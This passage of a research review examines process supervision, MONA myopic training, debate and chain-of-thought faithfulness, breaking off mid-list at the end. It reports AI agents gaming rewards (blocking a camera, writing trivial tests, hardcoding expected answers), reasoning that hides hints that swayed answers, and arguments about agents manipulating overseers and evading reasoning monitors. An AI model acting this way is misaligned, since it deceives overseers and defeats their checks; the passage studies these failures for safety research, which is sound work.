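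There is little evidence from training. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small Llama models, with one to eight billion parameters, as both provers and estimators on reading-comprehension questions. The estimators didn't learn to give reliable probabilities, and the provers often produced subclaims that had little to do with the original claim. Guan and Hou don't think this refutes the theory, and they didn't test obfuscated arguments. The models may have been too weak for either role.

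Debate more generally has had some success. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback) reports that a model trained directly on an AI judge's scores for maths tasks kept scoring higher, while its accuracy soon peaked and then fell. Training with debate reduced this problem.

### Which repairs work against which failures?

Scoring an argument by its weakest step guards against a single bad step. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) uses this rule because one error invalidates a proof, even though averaging the step scores worked slightly better in its tests. But the rule doesn't account for small doubts that add up over many steps. An argument with a hundred steps, each judged 99% likely to be correct, still scores 0.99.

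Multiplying the scores gives the correct 37% only if each score is the probability that the step is correct and the errors are independent. Zhang and colleagues point out that Monte Carlo scores don't meet this condition, because each one already estimates the chance of reaching the right answer from that point. Multiplying them therefore counts the same uncertainty repeatedly, and using the last score alone works better. The choice may matter little in practice, because the two rules gave average results within about a percentage point of each other in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026).

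Multiplying step scores also rewards leaving steps out. If ten steps are scored 0.95 each, their product is 0.60, and deleting one raises it to 0.63, even if the argument depends on that step. *StrictPRMBench* (2026) deleted necessary steps from solutions and compared the product with the geometric mean, which adjusts for length. The product was less stable in all 14 combinations of PRM and benchmark.

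The best defence against a shared assumption is to record which earlier statements each step depends on. If all three estimates of the foundation's strength cite the same soil survey, a grader can see that they aren't independent and examine the survey. *Grounding the Score* (2026) does something related for questions about images, checking a solution's claims about the image before trusting its step scores. Tracking dependencies also helps with accumulated doubt, because it shows which errors would occur together. But it can't reveal an assumption that nobody has written down.

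A change of meaning is easiest to notice when reading the whole argument. Missing evidence is harder to notice because it isn't in the argument, so the grader has to search for it or hear about it from an opponent who has a reason to mention it. Yeadon and colleagues found mild support for reading the whole argument. They had eight AI models check the physics solutions, either complete or one step at a time with the later steps hidden. On average, the models correctly identified the first false step in 26.1% of the flawed solutions when shown the complete solution, and in 19.6% when shown one step at a time. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because a model that judges every step separately has more chances to raise a false alarm.

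Checking the result works against all four failures, and against obfuscation, because nobody has to find the flaw. For example, a dishonest debater might argue that a number hundreds of digits long is prime by splitting the possible factors into ranges and claiming that none of the ranges contains a factor. Even if nobody can tell which range does, a standard test quickly shows that the number isn't prime.

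However, knowing the supposed answer can make graders worse at judging the steps. When Yeadon and colleagues told seven of the models that a solution's wrong answer was correct, the models flagged 66 percentage points fewer of these flawed solutions than when they had the true answer. In 177 cases, a model had found the exact error without seeing any answer, but in 98 of those it passed the solution when told that the wrong answer was right. Graders could easily be given a wrong answer by accident, because 16 of the 99 questions that the team reviewed closely had faulty reference answers.

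Training on the result is also outcome supervision, which creates an incentive to game the outcome measure. Developers could avoid this by using results only to measure how often approved arguments turn out to be false, and not as a reward. But the result of a thirty-year forecast would still come too late.

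## Does judging actions before their results are known avoid these problems?

Checking results exposes false arguments, but training on results gives a system an incentive to game them. Approving actions in advance is meant to avoid this by basing the reward on an overseer's forecast instead of the result. Farquhar and colleagues developed this idea into a training method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). It is the most developed reply to the objection that rewarding steps merely moves the incentive to cheat.

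### Where the foresight comes from

A useful agent has to do things now that pay off later. Ordinary reinforcement learning teaches this by reinforcing each action according to

reward now + expected later rewards

MONA removes the later rewards and puts the overseer's judgement in their place:

reward now + overseer's forecast of the action's usefulness

The training is myopic, or short-sighted, because nothing that happens after an action affects how strongly training reinforces it. The overseer can still think years ahead when deciding whether to approve an action. Farquhar and colleagues would let the overseer hear the agent's explanation, ask a language model for an assessment or spend thousands of hours on research, as long as nobody checks what the action led to.

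One of their test environments, Camera Dropbox, shows the difference. On a four-by-four grid, an agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 for each move. The designers want it to push in one box. The game ends when a camera sees a box go in, but the agent can block the camera's view with a box and then score twice. Suppose the honest route takes 5 moves and the blocking route takes 15 (these numbers are invented). Ordinary training compares the totals and favours blocking the camera, which scores 1.85 against 0.95 for the honest route.

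Under MONA, the overseer forecasts how many points the agent would go on to earn by doing the job as intended. A move towards the hole costs 0.01 and leaves four moves, so the forecast is 0.96 and the total is 0.95. A move towards the camera also costs 0.01 but leaves six moves, so the forecast is 0.94 and the total is 0.93. The agent therefore heads for the hole. The overseer doesn't need to know that the agent could block the camera, because a detour towards it looks like a waste of time anyway.

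Blocking the camera is multi-step reward hacking, in which an undesired strategy earns a high total reward and at least two of its steps are each necessary for that reward but not sufficient alone. Blocking earns nothing unless the agent then scores twice, and the agent can't score twice without blocking. In single-step reward hacking, one undesired action earns a high reward by itself, as when a chatbot flatters a user.

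MONA targets only multi-step reward hacking. Farquhar and colleagues count this as progress because they expect single actions to be easier to evaluate and less harmful when they go wrong. An agent with only one move can't prepare by disabling a sensor or leading its overseer into unfamiliar situations, and designers can make each step small enough to limit the damage.

### What the agent has a reason to control

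The main theorem about MONA concerns control incentives. An agent has an incentive to control something if controlling it could increase the quantity that training maximises. Ordinary training gives the agent an incentive, with each action, to control every later situation and reward. MONA limits this incentive to the situation right after the action, the immediate reward and the overseer's approval. To prove this, Farquhar and colleagues drew a diagram of what affects what and looked for paths from the action to the quantity that training maximises. MONA leaves later rewards out of that quantity, so no path runs through them.

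The result follows almost directly from the design, and it holds only if approval doesn't depend on later events. An agent can still gain by making a bad action look good to the overseer, but it can't gain by acting now to make the overseer easier to fool later.

In an appendix titled "No Guarantees", Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may game its reward even without an incentive to do so. It might accidentally take the first step of a trick because that step looks good on its own merits, then find that the second step brings an immediate reward. They consider such accidents much less dangerous than a search for tricks, because long deceptive plans are hard to find by chance. They also credit the AI researcher Richard Ngo with the worry that an agent might have long-term goals that its training never rewarded.

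### Trivial tests and a blocked camera

The clearest evidence for MONA comes from a two-step programming task. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, first wrote ten tests for a problem, each pairing an input with the output a correct program should give. It then wrote the program. Another copy of the model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The reward for the program depended on how many of the model's own tests it passed, with a small penalty for length. The researchers told the model to act as a bad programmer, because it was already so good at these problems that training could hardly improve it.

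MONA and ordinary training used the same scores. The only difference was that ordinary training also used the program's reward to reinforce the tests the model had written beforehand.

After about 500 updates, the model in ordinary training was writing the same trivial test ten times. When the task was to sort a list, it tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. The MONA model wrote a program that sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, the ordinarily trained models earned high rewards but did badly on thorough tests that the researchers had held back, while the MONA models did better on those tests despite earning lower rewards.

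The first signs of gaming appeared before it was clear from the training curves. For a problem about capitalising the first and last letters of each word, the ordinarily trained model wrote tests that contained only single words or nothing at all, while the MONA model also tested whole sentences.

Scoring steps wasn't enough to prevent gaming, since ordinary training had the same step scores. The experiment provides weaker evidence about the value of a good forecast, because the score for the tests ignored coverage, so nothing in MONA's training favoured thorough tests either. The model probably kept writing fairly varied tests because it did so at the start and training didn't discourage this.

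The MONA model sometimes also used a single-step trick, writing a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues note that this didn't increase the reward, but only because such programs are long and the reward penalised length.

In Camera Dropbox, the researchers varied the horizon, the number of steps over which training adds up rewards. With a horizon of one step, which is MONA, the agent pushed in a single box. As the horizon grew, the agent blocked the camera more often. The researchers also ran the experiment with neural networks, ten times for each method. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) confirmed the contrast from their released data, without repeating the full training. Ordinary training ended with the agent gaming the reward 91.5% of the time and doing the job as intended 7.7% of the time, compared with 0% and 99.9% for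 MONA.

MONA might have avoided blocking the camera only because it never came across the trick. To rule this out, Farquhar and colleagues applied MONA to a network that always blocked the camera. The network stopped doing so after about as many updates as MONA took to learn the task from scratch. A third experiment, on loan applications, showed the same contrast between MONA and ordinary training. A fourth, in which two agents bid against each other at auctions, was inconclusive because ordinary training didn't converge on gaming there either.

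### Why the forecast must ignore the result

Waiting to see how an action turns out would seem to make a forecast more accurate, but multi-step gaming returned when Farquhar and colleagues tried a cautious version of this. After each action, a frozen model, one that was no longer learning, finished the task, and the result served as the approval for that action. The agent in training couldn't coordinate with its future self because it didn't carry out the later steps, but it quickly learned to steer the frozen model instead.

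For example, in the programming task, suppose the approval for a set of tests were the score a frozen programmer got on them. Trivial tests would earn the highest approval, because any programmer can pass them. The agent wouldn't need to plan ahead, because the approval would already include the later reward that MONA is supposed to leave out. The same reasoning rules out step scores like those in *Math-Shepherd*, which also depend on results.

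Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of ways to produce approval, roughly from safest to least safe:

| How the overseer judges an action | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether it would help them finish the task themselves | Rejects good plans that the overseer couldn't carry out |
| Predicts how useful it will be if the agent continues | Gives no credit for benefits the overseer can't foresee |
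| Asks a better forecaster, such as a prediction market | The forecaster may expect a high reward without mentioning that it comes from gaming |
| Finishes the task themselves and sees what reward they get | The action may nudge the overseer into completing the trick |
| Lets the agent finish in a simulator | Brings back most of the incentives of ordinary training |
| Lets the agent finish in the real world | Is the same as ordinary training |

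They expect the second option to be right in many cases, and used it in their main experiments. The third complicates the use of AI forecasters as overseers, because a forecaster that only has to predict the reward has no incentive to report that the agent will get it by cheating.

### Does a useful forecast bring the incentive back?

Ngo argued in 2020, before MONA existed, that approval in advance wouldn't avoid the problems of reward. An overseer can train a useful agent only by approving of useful actions, and can recognise those only by predicting their results. The agent would then face much the same incentives as if it had been trained on the actual results.

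He supported this with an equivalence. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the value of an action under the best policy equals its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action that follows. Ngo put the overseer's approval in the place of that value. Let M(s, a) be the approval for action a in situation s, and let s′ be the situation that follows. The matching reward is

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ × max M(s′, a′)

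where γ is the discount factor and the maximum is taken over every action a′ available in the new situation. So for any approval scheme, there is a reward that would lead ordinary training to favour the same actions.

Farquhar and colleagues also proved that if the overseer's forecast equals the reward the best possible policy would go on to collect, MONA finds a policy that is best for the original reward. This helps if the reward is sound, but if it is flawed, MONA inherits the flaw. In Camera Dropbox, a perfect forecast of the agent's points would favour blocking the camera, because that leads to more points. The experiment avoided this because the researchers based the forecast on the intended task and counted a second box as a loss.

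One reply to Ngo's equivalence was that even an agent that acts at random is following the best policy for some reward, yet random actions rarely amount to a bid for power. The existence of a matching reward therefore doesn't show that an approval scheme is as dangerous as a simple reward, such as a point for every berry the agent collects.

Ngo's argument about manipulation is harder to answer. He imagined an agent that writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to include propaganda in favour of AI. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer has to imagine how the book will continue. If the overseer can predict the later paragraphs in detail, the imagined propaganda may persuade them to reward the opening that leads to it. If they can't, they also can't reward plans that depend on such details, such as making particular nuts and bolts months before they are needed to build a rocket.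 Ngo concluded that an overseer good enough to train a capable agent would probably also be open to manipulation.

Rohin Shah, later MONA's senior author, replied that people can judge actions without working out all their consequences, much as they rely on habits and rules of thumb in daily life. But he accepted that someone overseeing an agent more intelligent than themselves would probably have to focus on consequences. He hoped AI assistance would keep the overseer ahead of the agent. The two broadly agreed that this was their main disagreement.

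The MONA experiments leave that question open, because no overseer in them had to judge a long plan by a persuasive agent. The language models took only two steps, and the overseer of the programming task just had to check whether the tests were correct. In the Camera Dropbox experiment, a program calculated the forecasts.

The experiments support Ngo on a narrower point. In 2020, Shah suggested that an overseer could watch a whole attempt and then approve or reject each action in it. Ngo objected that early actions could manipulate the overseer into admiring the final result, and that every action leading up to it would then get credit. MONA rules out this kind of hindsight, and the frozen-model experiment shows what can happen without such a rule. When discussing the work of Farquhar and colleagues, Shah recommended a small exception for agents that use computers. The overseer could see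 the immediate effect of an action, such as the page that opens after a click, which would prevent many silly mistakes at little risk.

### Are mistaken approvals less dangerous than mistaken rewards?

Shah's main defence was that overseers will make mistakes under either method, but small mistakes in approval are less likely to encourage a catastrophe. For example, the bicycle on a short track could earn more points by going back and forth than by reaching the goal. Under myopic training with the same points, a move forward is worth 2 and a move back −1, so the bicycle always moves forward and reaches the goal.

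Mistakes in approval cause problems too. If the overseer wrongly prefers moving back at one spot on the track, the bicycle will get stuck there. That makes it useless, but it will have no incentive to do anything elaborate to protect its supply of points.

Shah's example was an agent in a boat-racing game that circled to collect points instead of finishing the race. A person judging each action wouldn't have approved of the circling. Shah admitted that a person handing out rewards would probably have prevented it as well, in which case the example would show only that people are better at judging actions than at setting rewards. Ngo thought this was true of tasks where people already know what the agent should do. For an agent that has to find new strategies, he expected it to be much easier to recognise a good outcome than to say which actions would lead there.

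Shah and Ngo also disagreed about power-seeking. Money, influence and protection from being shut down are useful for almost any goal, so an agent that maximises a simple reward has a reason to seek them. Shah argued that an overseer who saw an agent trying to take over the world to collect berries would disapprove. Ngo answered that an overseer who could notice this could also penalise it with an ordinary reward.

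Alex Turner, another AI researcher, pointed out that under myopic training the overseer judges each action separately, so a dangerous policy would require many mistaken approvals. If the overseer's mistakes are independent, it will almost never approve every step of a long harmful plan. Ngo argued that the mistakes would not be independent, because the overseer would judge every action by whether it seemed to lead to the same result. An overseer who wrongly believes that a project is harmless could approve every step of it.

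The first half of Shah's claim, that flawed rewards can be catastrophic, now has some theoretical support. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) studied agents that maximise a fixed score for outcomes, regardless of how they bring those outcomes about. They proved that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent will cause a catastrophe with almost any such score, unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what people want. The danger comes from the agent's competence, since a humanoid robot that moves at random will fall over, whereas a superintelligent robot with an arbitrary goal might rearrange the world to achieve it. Limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount prevents the catastrophe and still produces something valuable.

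The theorem doesn't cover objectives that judge actions directly, so it can't show that such objectives are safe. If the overseer approves actions just by predicting how well their outcomes will score, Ngo would say that the overseer has reintroduced the objective that Marklund and colleagues warn about.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the effect of mistakes in approval by adding random errors to the forecasts in Camera Dropbox. As the errors grew, the one-step agent failed at the task more often. A longer horizon restored its performance, and even with large errors, the agent did well at some horizon without blocking the camera. But the researchers could choose that horizon because they knew what the gaming looked like. A developer who can't recognise gaming would have to guess. Random errors are also a milder test than the errors Ngo worried about, because a manipulative agent would push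 the overseer's mistakes in one direction.

### Imperfect overseers and present-day systems

Heath took a first step towards a more realistic overseer for Camera Dropbox by training two simple models. One estimated the chance that an action belonged to the intended behaviour, and the other estimated the chance that it belonged to gaming the reward. The difference between the two estimates was the approval the agent received. In the best run, the agent never gamed the reward, but it did the job as intended only 11.9% of the time.

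This isn't strong evidence that a learned overseer is safe. An agent that nearly always fails has little opportunity to cheat, and the best run had only 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. Heath also ran most settings only once. Longer training could make the agent more useful or bring the gaming back. The second model also had to learn from examples already labelled as gaming, whereas MONA's main attraction is that the overseer doesn't have to recognise gaming.

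Developers would also have to decide how much an agent can do in one step. Farquhar and colleagues say that a step should be small enough that the overseer can evaluate it accurately and that it can't do unacceptable harm by itself. A weak agent's steps might be quite long, but nobody knows how short they would have to be for a system far more capable than people.

In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems that existed then. They thought developers could still detect gaming and correct it before it did serious harm. MONA would also lower measured performance, partly because an agent gets no credit for a brilliant move that its overseer can't foresee. Shah added at the time that there was little serious reward hacking.

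AI agents now often cheat, according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's report *The State of Reward Hacking in AI September 2026* (2026). They write answers to automated tests directly into their programs, exploit flaws in the tests, and reason openly about fooling the grader, sometimes after people have told them not to. MONA could help only with cheating that an agent prepares in earlier steps. It would not remove the incentive to copy the expected answers into a program in a single edit, because that takes only one step.

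## Does the approved reasoning produce the answer?

Graders of reasoning approve text, but safety depends on the computation that selects the answer, which the text may not describe. An overseer who approves actions in advance doesn't need to read the agent's thinking, because they judge the action itself. Suppose an AI medical assistant recommends a drug and writes that the patient's weak kidneys rule out the alternatives. Every line is true, and a grader approves them all. But the assistant would have recommended the same drug to a patient with healthy kidneys, because the user had mentioned wanting it. The approved argument played no part in the decision, and the grader couldn't have discovered this by checking the lines more carefully.

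Researchers use the word faithfulness for the degree to which written reasoning reflects what caused the answer.

### Three routes to the same text

The assistant's paragraph about kidneys could have come about in three ways. The model may have worked out its recommendation as it wrote, with later lines using earlier ones, so that the text caused the answer. A hidden cause, such as the user's wish, may have pushed both the text and the answer in the same direction. Or the model may have chosen the drug before it wrote anything and then produced a justification. The words can be identical in all three cases, so researchers tell the cases apart by changing something and seeing what happens to the answer.

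| What happened | Cut the text short and ask for an answer | Plant a mistake in an early line | Add a hint to the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text caused the answer | The answer often changes | The answer follows the mistake | Any effect is visible in the text |
| A hidden cause shaped both | It depends on when the cause takes effect | The answer stays the same | The answer moves, but the text omits the hint |
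| The text justified a settled answer | The answer stays the same | The answer stays the same | The answer moves, but the text omits the hint |

These results are typical but not conclusive. A model may correct a planted mistake, so an unchanged answer doesn't show that the text had no effect. A hint can also lead a model to write a slanted argument and then follow it, in which case the text does produce the answer but omits why the model argued that way. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) therefore ask developers to publish scores on several kinds of test. They found that no leading developer reports a comprehensive set.

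Two studies from 2023 established the methods, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). Turpin and colleagues added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer attributed to an authority. The models' answers shifted, but their explanations never mentioned the bias. A blog post, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, says that Turpin and colleagues tested and rejected the simple picture in which the question leads to the reasoning and the reasoning leads to the answer. Lanham and colleagues cut reasoning short and inserted mistakes into it, and found that the answers depended on the written reasoning much more in some tasks than in others.

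### How often does the reasoning mention a hint?

The best-known figures come from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025). According to Young, the researchers added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions and examined cases where a hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning disclosed the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. When models learned through reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward, their reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

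Young repeated the test on 12 open models with 498 questions. Each hint pointed to a wrong answer, and 10,276 times a model switched to it. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the reasoning showed that it had relied on the hint. The rate was 69.7% overall and ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% between models, with almost no relation to their size. It also depended on the kind of hint:

| Hint | Reasoning disclosed it |
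|---|---|
| "You chose this answer in an earlier conversation" | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor favours this answer | 53.9% |
| The answer appears in the question's metadata | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained the answer key without permission | 79.4% |

These numbers depend heavily on what counts as disclosure. Under a second method, which counted certain keywords as disclosure, the rate for the professor hint was 97.3% instead of 53.9%. So in many cases the reasoning mentioned the professor but didn't present the professor's view as a reason for the answer. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, nearly twice what Chen and colleagues had found, but Young attributes the gap to more explicit hints, a looser definition and possible changes to the model.

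Graders would also miss most mentions of the hint if they read only the final answer shown to users and not the longer reasoning before it. By a rough keyword count, the models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning but in only 28.6% of their final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that leaving out a hint isn't the same as being unfaithful, because we shouldn't expect a model's internal computation to translate neatly into a step-by-step account. That is a fair criticism of the label "unfaithful", but a grader still doesn't learn about an influence that changed the answer.

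A careful step grader might reject many of the answers in Young's test anyway, because an argument for a wrong answer usually has a flaw. Hints that point to the right answer are a bigger problem. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. With a helpful hint, a model can write a flawless solution that gives the grader no errors to mark down.

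### Answers that arrive before the reasoning

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured when DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B settle on an answer. They cut off each model's reasoning at many points and asked for the answer. They also trained probes, small classifiers that predict the final answer from a model's internal activity. For comparison, they had another language model read the text so far and report whether the reasoning had reached a conclusion.

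On questions that mostly test recall, the probes and the forced answers matched the final answer with high accuracy almost from the start, well before the reader could find a conclusion in the text. On graduate-level science questions, all three began near chance and improved together for DeepSeek-R1. For GPT-OSS, the gap between the reader and the other two methods shrank by only about half, so some of its reasoning on hard questions was still for show.

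When Boppana and colleagues stopped the models as soon as a probe was confident, they cut up to 80% of the text on the easier questions and 30% on the harder ones, with similar accuracy. Most of the lines a step grader checked on the easier set would have been unnecessary for the answer. But some of the reasoning was genuine, since moments when a model backtracked or had a sudden realisation occurred almost entirely in responses where the probes also detected a large shift.

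The larger the model, the earlier a probe could generally read its answer to the recall questions. A large model may therefore not need some of the text that a small model needs to reach an answer.

### Nonsense that helps

Written steps can also improve a model's answers without meaning what they appear to mean. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Before giving a path, each model wrote a trace of A*, a standard algorithm that keeps exploring whichever square looks most promising. A* follows exact rules, so a program could check every entry in the trace.

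The team then trained other models on swapped traces. Each maze came with its own correct path but the trace from a different maze, so the steps were unrelated to the problem.

| Training data | Mazes solved | Solved mazes with a valid trace |
|---|---|---|
| Paths only | 10.0% | – |
| Correct traces and paths | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| Swapped traces and correct paths | 83.3% | 0% |

On a less regular kind of maze, the models trained on swapped traces solved 89.1%, compared with 56.2% for those trained on correct traces. In a smaller experiment, accuracy fell when Valmeekam and colleagues mixed some swapped traces in with the correct ones, then recovered as the share of swapped traces grew. They suggest that the traces' consistency mattered more than their correctness.

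The researchers also continued training with reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR). On the irregular mazes, this raised the share solved by the model that had learned from correct traces from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its solutions with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. On the regular mazes, that share stayed at about 98%. Outcome training can therefore make right answers less likely to come with sound steps, though it doesn't always.

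A process reward model that checked these traces would have given the swapped-trace model no reward, even though that model was better at solving the mazes. A more dangerous model would write valid steps and get its answer some other way. The maze experiment doesn't show this happening, because checking a valid trace doesn't reveal whether the model used it.

The result may not apply to large language models. The maze models had about 380 million parameters and no exposure to human language, so their symbols had no meaning before training. The check was also strict, since one bad entry invalidated a trace that could run to thousands of tokens. Still, the team reports largely consistent results from fine-tuning a pre-trained 8-billion-parameter model.

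### When a model has to write

Defenders of written reasoning reply that on a hard enough problem, the model has to use the text to reach its answer. Most current language models are transformers, which pass information upwards through a fixed stack of layers to produce each token. A result from the top layers can get back to the bottom only as a written token. A long chain of dependent calculations therefore has to pass through the text.

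Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, turned this into a number. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of operations, each waiting for the one before, that a model can carry out between readable points. For Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model working with T tokens of text, they calculated that

depth ≤ 11,322 + 20 × log₂ T

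Doubling the amount of text adds only 20 operations. In a recurrent design, which carries hidden information from one token to the next, the depth can grow in proportion to T, so the argument for written reasoning is much weaker.

The calculation shows that the text must carry information, but that information could differ from what a reader would take from the words. To argue that the two match, Brown-Cohen and colleagues also assume that a model trained to imitate human writing will tend to use words as people do. They expect this to become less true the more training rewards something else. The maze models were never trained to imitate human writing, which may be why nonsense worked so well for them.

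METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) reports a direct test of the reply. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gave three models maths problems that they had failed ten times out of ten, along with clues to the answers. Some clues stated the answer, while others had to be worked out, such as one that gave the answer as 4,002 plus the number of characters in a Latin phrase. A model that answered correctly had almost certainly used the clue.

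METR applied two standards: strict faithfulness, which required the reasoning to acknowledge the clue, and relaxed faithfulness, which also accepted reasoning that showed every major step in working the clue out. Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 * 2", and a model writes that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. This reasoning fails the strict standard but passes the relaxed one.

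In 21,272 runs with clues that the models couldn't use without writing out their working, METR found only three that plausibly failed the relaxed standard. Under the strict standard, the models were unreliable even with complex clues. For process supervision, a grader needs to see both the working and the model's reason for doing it, but these runs often showed only the working.

An AI detector that saw the reasoning but not the clue caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of honest solutions. At those rates, if only 1% of solutions used a clue, about four in five flags would be false. METR had to prompt the models in an unnatural way to make them use clues reliably, and this prompting may have made them mention the clues more often.

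### The range of tasks that need writing is shrinking

METR's result applies only to tasks that a model can't do without writing out its reasoning, and that set of tasks has shrunk quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the set of tasks Astra can do without a chain of thought is "greatly expanded" compared with earlier models, including tasks that demand an immediate numerical answer. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that, without writing anything first, Astra can complete about half of the tasks that take a person between 15 and 40 minutes. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had forecast seven minutes by 2028 and half an hour by the end of the decade. The estimate for Astra is rough because it solved nearly every task in their tests.

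A deeper network may not be the explanation. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) found that depth has grown slowly across open models, and they quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, Astra has learned to do far more with a similar depth. A network's depth limits how much unwritten calculation it can do, and earlier models may have been nowhere near that limit. Sheffield and colleagues warn that designs which feed internal states back into the model could greatly raise the limit.

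Astra's reasoning is less revealing in ordinary use as well. In OpenAI's tests, it gave less information than its predecessor's to a monitor that read only the reasoning, mainly because Astra wrote less. Most of the gap closed when Astra wrote at length, but it remained in two tests, one of which involved patients' opinions on health questions. In those two, information that the testers had added shifted Astra's answers, while its reasoning gave what looked like an independent rationale. Yet Astra's final answers to the health questions cited the added information more often than its predecessor's did, so the reasoning, which graders would normally score, was less candid than the answers.

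### What does a step grade change?

Training on step scores can change how a model chooses its answer or only the steps it writes, depending on how the steps and the answer are connected.

Step grading has the clearest benefit when later steps use the graded one. Suppose the medical assistant records a patient's weight in pounds as if it were kilograms, then calculates a dose from it. A grader marks that line wrong, and training makes the correct conversion more likely, which changes the dose. Step grading works as its advocates hoped on problems like this.

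If the model has settled on its answer before writing its reasoning, the step score depends only on the justification. Training might still change the answer by accident, since the same network produces both, but nothing in the training favors better answers.

If the user's wish drives the assistant's drug recommendation but doesn't appear in the stated reasoning, the assistant can raise its score either by no longer responding to the wish or by writing a better justification. When the wish leads to the wrong drug, the justification must contain an error or a gap, which a good enough grader will penalize. When the wish leads to an acceptable drug, the justification can be perfect, so the assistant can score well without changing. Grading steps for correctness therefore discourages a hidden influence only where it produces mistakes that the grader can see. The influence survives wherever it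 is harmless in training, including in cases where it would do harm later.

In the problem about Tyrion's face masks, the model wrote "2 days in a day" but then correctly multiplied by two. It may have used the right number of days and worded the line badly, in which case a low mark would teach it little besides better wording. The same doubt applies to the wider results of Uesato and colleagues, where imitating human solutions improved the steps much more than the answers. Training on human steps may have fixed careless reasoning that happened to work, or it may mostly have improved the write-up. Step labels can't show which happened, but planting mistakes in the solutions could.

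*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes another test, based on the idea that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. The test doesn't require access to the model's internals, and the paper concludes that models' explanations do help. For the medical assistant, a developer could change the patient's kidney function and see whether the recommendation changes as the reasoning implies, then change the user's stated wish and see whether the recommendation follows that instead. Running this test before and after step training would directly measure the training's effect. If step scores rise but the reasoning predicts the model's behaviour no better, training has mainly improved how the reasoning is presented.

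Developers can also design a system so that its answer depends on the approved reasoning. With task decomposition, the component that makes the recommendation can receive only the approved notes and not the conversation with the user, so the user's wish can reach it only through text that someone has checked. Young cites Radhakrishnan and colleagues, who found that splitting questions into subquestions made reasoning more faithful, and Lyu and colleagues, whose method has the model translate a question into a program that a computer then runs. Running the program guarantees that the written steps produce the answer. A hidden influence can still affect which facts go into the notes or which program the model writes, and many questions, including most of those Ought had in mind, can't be turned into a program.

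## Does supervising written reasoning shape what a model thinks and wants?

Step graders read a model's written reasoning, but training on their scores changes the model itself. A language model has no separate set of parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine its output) for presenting its reasoning. When training makes an approved step more likely, it alters internal processing that can also affect the model's behavior elsewhere. But many kinds of internal processing can produce the same approved step.

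In a simple form of reinforcement learning, each parameter changes in proportion to

(score of the line − average score) × (effect of the parameter on the line's log-probability)

If a line of the model's written reasoning scores above average, training strengthens whatever in the model made that line likely. The training formula includes the line's score and text, but not why the model wrote the line.

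Suppose one version of the medical assistant picks the drug it expects to help the patient most, and another picks the drug it expects its grader to approve. Whenever the grader is right, both write the same paragraph about the patient's kidneys and get the same score, so training favors neither. They behave differently only when the grader is wrong about a drug, or when there is no grader.

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system learns a goal that fits its training but differs from the intended goal in new situations. A goal here means whatever the system's choices tend to bring about, whether or not it has feelings. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known case in which an agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right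 instead of seeking the coin.

### Good private thinking earns approval

In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, Byrnes raised this problem for approval in advance. A system that thinks for an hour before each proposal will get better scores if it thinks well, and thinking well involves abilities that could also make it dangerous:

- It plans ahead and breaks problems into subgoals.
- It invents new strategies, which people don't have to understand because they see only the proposal.
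- It works out how the auditor would react to different proposals.
- It keeps track of what it is confused about, so that it can spend more time on those points.

None of these abilities is harmful in itself. But a system that cared about what happened after its next proposal could use them to make that proposal the first step of a long plan. Byrnes doubts that a lack of practice at planning in the outside world would stop it. He tentatively compares the system to people who suspect that the universe is a simulation. If they are right, nobody has ever been rewarded for acting outside the simulation, yet some people still think about how to influence whatever lies beyond it.

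Byrnes also thinks a capable system would probably come to care about later events, even under myopic training. His argument runs as follows:

1. Overseers approve a proposal partly because of what they expect to happen next.
2. Their expectations are often right, so a system that can predict the future is better at predicting their approval.
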